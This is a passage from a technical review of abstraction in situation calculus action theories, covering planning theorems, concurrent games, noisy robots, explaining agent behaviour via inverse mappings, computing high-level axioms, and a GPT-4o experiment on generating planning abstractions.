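- *Constraint 13* requires every execution of the program to terminate. The agent can then run the program without planning at the low level, as what the paper calls a "dumb executor".
- *Constraint 15* requires only that the agent have a strategy for completing the program whatever the reactions.

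A program that lets the agent choose between a through road and a dead end violates Constraint 13 but can satisfy Constraint 15, because the agent can avoid the dead end. The program for driveSafely violates both. The tireworld's own mapping satisfies both because each high-level action is one drive followed by at most one repair that always succeeds. Neither constraint gives the agent control over the outcome, so the agent may complete driveAndTryFix and still have a flat.

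The main result is Theorem 17 of the extended version, which the conference version numbers 16. Write AgtCanForce(φ, s) if the agent has a strategy that reaches φ from s however the environment reacts. Suppose the models Mh and Ml are m-bisimilar, the mapping is proper and Constraint 15 holds. If a sequence α of high-level system actions is executable in Mh and AgtCanForce(φ, do(α, S0)) holds there, then Ml contains a run of ms(α), and

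`∀s. Do(ms(α), S0, s) ⊃ AgtCanForce(mf(φ), s)`

So if the agent has a strong plan for φ at the high level, it also has a strong plan for the translated goal after *any* refinement of what has happened so far. The proof builds the plan for the translated goal step by step. Constraint 15 gives the agent a way to complete the first high-level action, and the proper mapping guarantees that whatever the environment does corresponds to a reaction from which the high-level strategy can continue.

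Theorem 18 (Theorem 17 in the conference version) extends the result from goals to tasks written as high-level programs without concurrency. For example, the agent may have to go to location 31 and then to location 13. This task is more complex than just reaching 13, but a strategy for it is easier to find because the program includes a useful intermediate stop.

These results need far fewer assumptions than the 2018 theorem, but they apply only to fully observable domains. The strategy is a function of the actual situation, and the theorems compare one high-level model with one low-level model, so they do not cover a driver who must first find out where the spares are.

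### Correcting the printed strategy

The strategies in the paper do not reach location 13. At both levels, the agent drives only to an unvisited neighboring location that has a spare. This takes it from 11 to 21, then 31, then 22. The neighbors of 22 are 31, which the agent has already visited, and 12 and 13, which have no spares. No rule for driving applies, so the agent waits at 22 forever. The conference and extended versions contain the same mistake.

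The repair is to exempt the destination from the requirement. The low-level strategy then becomes:

| Situation | Next action |
|---|---|
| The car is at 13 | stop |
| The car is at another location l and has a flat | fixFlatTire(l) |
| The car is at another location o without a flat, and a road leads to an unvisited d with `Spare(d) ∨ d = 13` | drive(o, d) |
| Anything else | wait |

With this change, exactly one drive qualifies at each stop, and the agent follows the strong route. The high-level strategy needs the same exemption, but it has no separate rule for repairs because driveAndTryFix includes them. The error is in the example and doesn't affect the theorems. The example shows little of the savings from abstraction, however, because the domain is so small that the high-level strategy is only one rule shorter than the low-level one.

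### Several agents moving at once

Other agents can be harder to plan for than chance events such as a flat tire, because they make their own choices. *Abstraction of Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Lespérance, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to games in which all players move at the same time. The only action is tick(m1, …, mn), which combines one move from each player. The mapping sends each high-level move to a program of low-level moves, and a high-level tick to the synchronized execution of those programs.

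The new difficulty is timing, because if one player needs two low-level moves and another needs three, no low-level moment corresponds to the end of the high-level tick. All players must therefore start and finish their high-level moves together. In the paper's repair shop example, a robot repairs an item by diagnosing and then fixing it, and a shipper packs an item and then drops it off. Moves that would take only one step, such as assigning an item to a robot, include an extra wait. Explicit synchronization moves would be more flexible.

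Theorem 11 carries properties of m-bisimilar games from the high level to the low level if each agent can complete its high-level moves whatever the others do, the refinements of different joint moves are distinct, and the low-level theory tracks when a joint move ends. These properties are expressed in a logic that describes what groups of agents can force to happen. For example, the dispatcher and the first repair robot can ensure that some item eventually gets repaired, and the shop's staff can ensure that every item that arrives is eventually shipped.

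The theorem as stated also covers negated formulas, such as the claim that a group *cannot* force an outcome, but it is false for some of them. The proof shows only that high-level abilities carry down to the low level, whereas negation would also require low-level abilities to carry up. In an invented game, two players choose heads or tails simultaneously, and the first player wants the choices to match. At the high level, that player cannot force a match. At the low level, each choice takes two moves. The second player shows a coin and then waits, while the first player waits and then shows a coin. Completed rounds still correspond exactly, but the first player can now see the other coin and copy it. The theorem is therefore safe to use for properties like the two from the repair shop, but a high-level proof that a group cannot do something does not show that the group cannot do it at the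 low level.

Lespérance and colleagues assume that every player can observe the full state and all past moves, and they plan to extend the framework to games with imperfect information. They also expect people will still have to help choose the abstract vocabulary and mapping.

### Noisy robots

A strong plan must work for every possible reaction, however unlikely. For a robot with imperfect wheels and sensors, probabilities are often more useful. Hofmann and Belle (2022), in *Using Abstraction for Interpretable Robot Programs in Stochastic Domains*, adapt the framework to a version of the situation calculus with degrees of belief. Their robot drives toward a wall and then away from it. Its sonar reading is correct with probability 0.8 and is a meter too high or too low with probability 0.1 each. A move of one meter goes as intended with probability 0.6 and is a meter too long or too short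 with probability 0.2 each.

The low-level program makes the robot move and measure repeatedly until the robot is certain that it is at most 2 meters from the wall, and then until it is certain that it is more than 5 meters away. One sample run takes 17 actions, including a move that leaves the robot in place and several wrong readings. The high-level theory has two places, near and far, and one noiseless action, goto, which the mapping translates into the appropriate loop. In the high-level theory, the whole run is goto(near); goto(far). The designer has to write the mapping but can reuse it for other programs in the same domain.

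The example also needs a small correction because its initial situations do not match. The high-level theory starts the robot at near, which the mapping defines as at most 2 meters from the wall, but the low-level robot starts at 3 meters. Starting the low-level robot at 2 meters would fix this.

Hofmann and Belle point out in *Abstracting Noisy Robot Programs* (2023) that an abstraction without probabilities lets ordinary planning methods work on probabilistic problems. Hofmann adds in the thesis *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) that the abstract program can use a simpler logic without probabilities and still be a sound and complete abstraction of the noisy program.

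However, goto hides both how long a journey takes and the chance of a long delay. The robot could keep moving and measuring for any number of steps, although long delays become increasingly improbable. If an adversarial environment picked the worst outcome each time, the loop might never end, so goto would fail Constraint 15. A user who needs the robot at the far position within a minute has to use the low-level model to find the probability that it arrives in time.

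## Explaining behaviour in high-level terms, and where the terms come from

The planning results show how to turn a high-level plan into a low-level one, but a client or manager watching an agent needs a short high-level account of the low-level actions that have already occurred. Banihashemi and colleagues obtain this account by applying the refinement mapping in reverse. They suggest that this could be useful in explainable AI, the research on making the behavior of AI systems understandable to people.

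### From low-level actions to a description

Suppose the agent's low-level actions have led to situation S. A sequence α of high-level actions is a possible description of what happened if `Do(m(α), S0, S)` is satisfiable together with the low-level theory, that is, if the agent's actions are a complete refinement of α in at least one low-level model.

If the high-level theory is a sound abstraction, α is also executable in at least one high-level model. A user can then assume that α has occurred and ask what follows:

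| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Might φ be true now? | φ is true after α in some high-level model where α is executable |
| Must φ be true now? | φ is true after α in every such model |
| Might the action β come next? | α followed by β is executable in some high-level model |

One history can have several high-level descriptions, even if the low-level theory has only one model. In Banihashemi and colleagues' example, the high-level action A maps to C | D and B maps to D | E, so an agent that performs D may have carried out A or B. For instance, if A is "take a break", by having coffee or going for a walk, and B is "exercise", by going for a walk or a swim, then a walk fits both descriptions.

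Constraint 1 rules out such ambiguity. For any two different high-level actions α and α′, with specific objects as their parameters, the low-level theory must entail three conditions:

- (a) `Do(m(α), s, s′) ⊃ ¬∃δ. Trans*(m(α′), s, δ, s′)`. A complete run of α is never also a complete or partial run of α′. The walk breaks this condition. So would a theory that had "deliver" alongside separate high-level actions for unloading and getting a signature, because the same two steps could then be one action or two.
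- (b) Once a run of α is complete, it cannot continue. Adding another low-level action never gives a longer run of α, not even a partial one. Suppose "alert the customer" means knocking one or more times. Two knocks could then be one alert or two.
- (c) `Do(m(α), s, s′) ⊃ s < s′`. Every run of α contains at least one low-level action. Suppose "check the weather" maps to the bare test ¬BadWeather?, which adds nothing to the history. The agent could then have checked any number of times without leaving a trace.

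Under Constraint 1, a history that consists entirely of complete refinements has exactly one high-level description in any given low-level model.

Many histories stop partway through a high-level action, so the method first finds the largest part that it can describe. Let ANYSEQHL be, as before, the program that runs any sequence of refinements of high-level actions. The *largest prefix* of a history s is the situation s′ that satisfies

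`Do(ANYSEQHL, S0, s′) ∧ s′ ≤ s ∧ ∀s″. (s′ < s″ ≤ s ⊃ ¬Do(ANYSEQHL, S0, s″))`

Every history has exactly one largest prefix that a sequence of high-level actions could have produced, because the empty history always qualifies and two different prefixes of the same history always differ in length. The *inverse mapping*, written m⁻¹, returns the sequence of high-level actions that produced this prefix.

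### Route A, and a false forecast

Suppose shipment 123 has traveled along roads a and b, and the low-level theory has only one model. The inverse mapping returns takeRoute(123, RtA, W, L2), so the manager learns that the agent took route A. If the shipment had traveled only along road a, the mapping would have returned the empty sequence, because no high-level action would have been complete. An observer could still infer that the agent was on route A, since no other high-level action begins with a road to L1.

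Given this description, the high-level theory entails that the shipment is now at L2. It also rules out delivery as the next action because the shipment is not yet at the cafe. This again relies on the unstated assumption that a shipment is in only one place at a time.

The forecast of the next route is less reliable. The high-level theory does not include the fact that 123 has priority, so it allows either route B or route C next, although route B is impossible at the low level. With a sound but incomplete theory like this one, a manager can trust conclusions about what must be true and which actions cannot be completed. A conclusion that something *may* happen means only that the high-level theory does not rule it out.

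Making the abstraction complete removes the false forecast. A monitoring program could also check each forecast at the low level by testing whether the action's program can run to completion from the current situation.

### Behavior that the vocabulary does not cover

Constraint 1 ensures that a description is unique, but the description may leave out much of what the agent did. Constraint 2 therefore requires all possible behavior to fit the high-level vocabulary:

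`∀s. Executable(s) ⊃ ∃δ. Trans*(ANYSEQHL, S0, δ, s)`

Every executable low-level history must be a complete or partial run of some sequence of high-level actions. Any low-level actions left over after the history's largest prefix that is a complete run are then the beginning of a single high-level action.

The delivery example does not satisfy Constraint 2. Its axioms let the agent unload shipment 123 twice, because unload(123) requires only that the shipment be at its destination. But in the program for deliver(123), the signature must come immediately after the first unloading. If the agent takes routes A and C, unloads twice and then gets the signature, the inverse mapping returns the two routes but no delivery, even though the shipment is unloaded and signed for. No later action can be added to the description either, because every longer prefix includes the second unloading.

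An agent that moved two shipments together, one road at a time, would cause the same problem, because ANYSEQHL finishes each high-level action before starting the next and so cannot produce a history in which two of them overlap.

Banihashemi and colleagues mention a weaker alternative to Constraint 2, in which a designer writes a program specifying what the low-level agent may do, and only the runs of that program must fit the vocabulary. This would be enough for an agent that reliably unloads once, but it would not help with a malfunctioning agent, whose behavior a manager may most need to understand. Still, a monitoring program could raise an alarm when the leftover actions cannot be the beginning of any high-level action.

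*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* extends the method to nondeterministic domains, where descriptions also include environment reactions, such as a flat tire that the agent fixed. Condition (a) is too strict for these domains because it counts partial runs that can never be completed. In the tireworld, the program for a drive with a flat can begin with a drive that causes no flat and get stuck only at its final test, so the condition fails for the tireworld mapping. Counting only partial runs that can still be completed fixes this and still guarantees a unique description.

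### How much the description explains

A manager who reads "The agent took route A" learns what the agent did, but not why. A basic action theory does not represent the agent's goals, so the inverse mapping cannot recover the reason for a choice. The high-level theory can still help answer some why-questions. If a manager asks why the agent did not take route B, and the theory includes the fact that shipment 123 has priority, the precondition axiom gives the answer that priority shipments may not use route B. That might satisfy a customer, but it would not satisfy a dispatcher who is deciding whether to wait for better weather, because Priority covers both bad weather and express shipments.

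Incomplete information causes another difficulty. Suppose "deliver express" and "deliver standard" each begin with a test of the shipment's class, followed by the same unloading and signature. Constraint 1 holds, because only one of the tests can succeed in any model. But if the low-level theory does not determine the shipment's class, the same history is an express delivery in some models and a standard one in others. Banihashemi and colleagues say one would have to consider all the possible descriptions or restrict the theories further, and they leave this for future work.

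The method also requires a low-level theory of what the agent's actions do and a record of those actions. It doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings, so in principle it could describe the behaviour of a robot controlled by a neural network. Someone would first have to write axioms for the robot's actions, and the description would not reveal how the network chose those actions.

Evidence on whether abstraction helps people understand explanations comes from other kinds of systems. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested explanations derived from answer set programs, sets of logical rules that a solver can use to find solutions. In a simplified version of one task, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. If all the flowers being considered have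 spiky leaves, an explanation can leave out that condition, which is called *removal*. If living in water and living in mud both show that a flower needs water, an explanation can combine them as "water or mud". This is called *clustering* and resembles the way Priority combines bad weather with express status.

Saribatur and colleagues randomly assigned participants to full explanations, removal, clustering or both. Participants saw two explained examples in each of three domains (flowers, mushrooms and cacti), then classified six new cases per domain without explanations. Clustering significantly improved accuracy, and removal significantly reduced response times. These results support the use of abstract terms, but participants were learning rules for classifying plants and fungi, which may differ from following what an agent does over time or predicting its next action.

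People can also want the details that abstraction removes. In one comparison in *Explainable agency* (2024), a study of preferences for simple or complex explanations, participants rated an abstracted explanation 5.51 on average for sufficient detail and the unabstracted one 5.89. The unabstracted explanation also scored higher for completeness (5.89 against 5.35), but trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly.

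An explanation may even need to add detail. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on explainable planning, describes a study in which people judged whether a simulated robot's plans were valid and optimal. They had a floor map and could ask for explanations that revealed facts about the map they did not know. Most judged the plans correctly. The inverse mapping, by contrast, describes the robot's actions in terms that a designer has already chosen. Someone who wants to know whether route A was a good choice might find it more useful to learn that road e is closed than to get a shorter description.

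### Computing the high-level theory

Model checkers, programs that verify other systems, often build abstractions automatically by grouping states that behave alike. Banihashemi and colleagues point out that their abstractions come from the user, with fluents and actions that are meant to be meaningful to people. The user therefore has to choose the terms and write the refinement mapping. Researchers have made more progress on the next step, computing the high-level axioms from the low-level theory and the mapping.

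Kailun Luo and colleagues approached this in 2020 through *forgetting*, an operation that removes symbols from a theory and keeps every conclusion that does not mention them. For example, a theory might state that shipment 123 is express, and that it has priority if and only if it is express or the weather is bad. Forgetting the weather and the express status leaves the conclusion that 123 has priority. The designer of the delivery theory left out this fact, which led to the false forecast about route B.

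According to Banihashemi and colleagues, this method yields a sound and complete abstraction if different refinements of the same high-level sequence cannot be told apart in high-level terms. The resulting abstraction may be in second-order logic, which can quantify over properties and relations as well as objects, and it may not have the form of a basic action theory.

A mapping is *Markovian* if the current values of the high-level fluents determine which high-level actions are possible and what their effects will be. If the mapping also meets this condition, the method produces the more familiar precondition and successor state axioms, though these may still contain second-order formulas. In the propositional case, where each fluent is either true or false, a sound and complete abstraction can always be computed for a Markovian mapping.

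In *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024, published at AAAI 2025), Fang, Wang and colleagues compute the axioms by manipulating formulas directly. Their high-level language is limited to true-or-false values and integers, with addition, subtraction, comparison and divisibility by fixed numbers. In this kind of arithmetic, one can rewrite any formula with quantifiers as an equivalent formula without them. The low-level language is richer and can express, for example, that one block is somewhere above another in a tower. To make the computation work, they restrict the mapping and allow only a class of low-level programs they call guarded actions. From these they compute the high-level initial facts, preconditions and successor state axioms, but the designer still has to supply the mapping.

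### Building an abstraction step by step

An engineer may not know in advance which mapping will work. In July 2026, at a workshop in Lisbon, Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli presented *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions*. The engineer makes one change at a time, and the method either generates the new axioms or rejects the change with an explanation of the problem. Because a sound abstraction of a sound abstraction is itself sound, the steps can build on one another.

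Their example is a travel booking system. The engineer introduces the action bookHotelRoom(c, r, h), with which customer c books room r at hotel h, and maps it to this program:

`selectHotelRoom(c, r, h); if HasRewardPlan(c, h) then applyHotelReward(c, r, h); payHotelRoom(c, r, h)`

Regression through the program gives the new action's precondition. Paying requires a selected room and a payment method, but the program's first step selects the room, so the new action doesn't require one to be selected already. It still requires that the room is available, that the customer has a payment method, and that basic facts hold, such as c being a customer. Regression also gives the action's effects. The action makes a fluent true if the fluent was false before and the program makes it true.

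For deterministic programs without loops, this step always produces a sound and complete abstraction. So does adding a new fluent defined in terms of existing ones, such as BookedHotelRoom for a room that the customer has selected and paid for. Dropping low-level fluents is riskier, because an action's effect may depend on one of them.

For example, the engineer wants to hide a customer's exact balance of reward points and keep only HasRewardBenefit, which is true if the customer has a reward plan and at least 100 points. Each booking with a reward plan adds 100 points. If no balance starts below zero and no action reduces it, the engineer can safely hide the balance, because such a booking always makes HasRewardBenefit true and nothing makes it false again.

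The abstraction fails once the theory includes redeemRewardPoints, which subtracts 100 points. The example's customer, Mary, starts with 100 points. Two possible histories show the problem:

| History | Balance | Benefit now | After one more redemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary books room r1 | 200 | yes | 100 points, benefit remains |
| Mary books room r1 and redeems 100 points | 100 | yes | 0 points, benefit lost |

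Every high-level fluent has the same value after both histories, since Mary has booked the same room and has the benefit in each. But the next redemption has different results, so the mapping is not Markovian and no successor state axiom in high-level terms can predict the redemption's effect.

When the high-level fluents do not capture an action's effects, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance advise replacing the action or adding fluents that make the necessary distinctions. A fluent for "at least 200 points" would only move the problem to balances of 200 and 300. Keeping the balance itself, or the number of redemptions it allows, would solve it. The printed successor state axiom for the balance needs correcting, because it gives Mary both her old and her new balance after a booking. The paper's effect axioms, which the table follows, are correct.

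Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli have not yet built a tool that carries out the whole procedure. They also leave loops and nondeterministic programs for future work, so the method does not cover takeRoute, whose program lets the agent choose among roads.

### Asking a language model for the terms

The journal article suggests that large language models might help generate useful abstractions. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*. They gave the model a detailed planning domain, one problem in that domain, a short description and the purpose of the abstraction. They asked it to produce an abstract domain and problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

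In some tasks, GPT-4o had to merge alternatives, such as booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb, into a single action for booking accommodation. In others, it had to combine a sequence, such as entering a username and a password, into "login", or drop a detail such as the view from a room. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance checked the results with planning software and human experts. GPT-4o made almost no errors when dropping details, more when merging alternatives or combining sequences, and more still when it had to do both. It was better at abstracting actions than the fluents that go with them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what current models can do.

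In the experiment, the language model was not asked for a refinement mapping, and its abstractions were not formally proved sound. The 2026 paper on the incremental method proposes combining the two approaches by having a language model suggest high-level fluents, actions and mappings, which the logical method would then test. Such a test could catch an error like the one about reward points, but it would not show whether people would understand the terms, because the proofs do not depend on what the symbols are called. If a designer renamed Delivered to Lost throughout the high-level theory and the mapping, the abstraction would still be sound, but the manager would read that shipment 123 had been lost.
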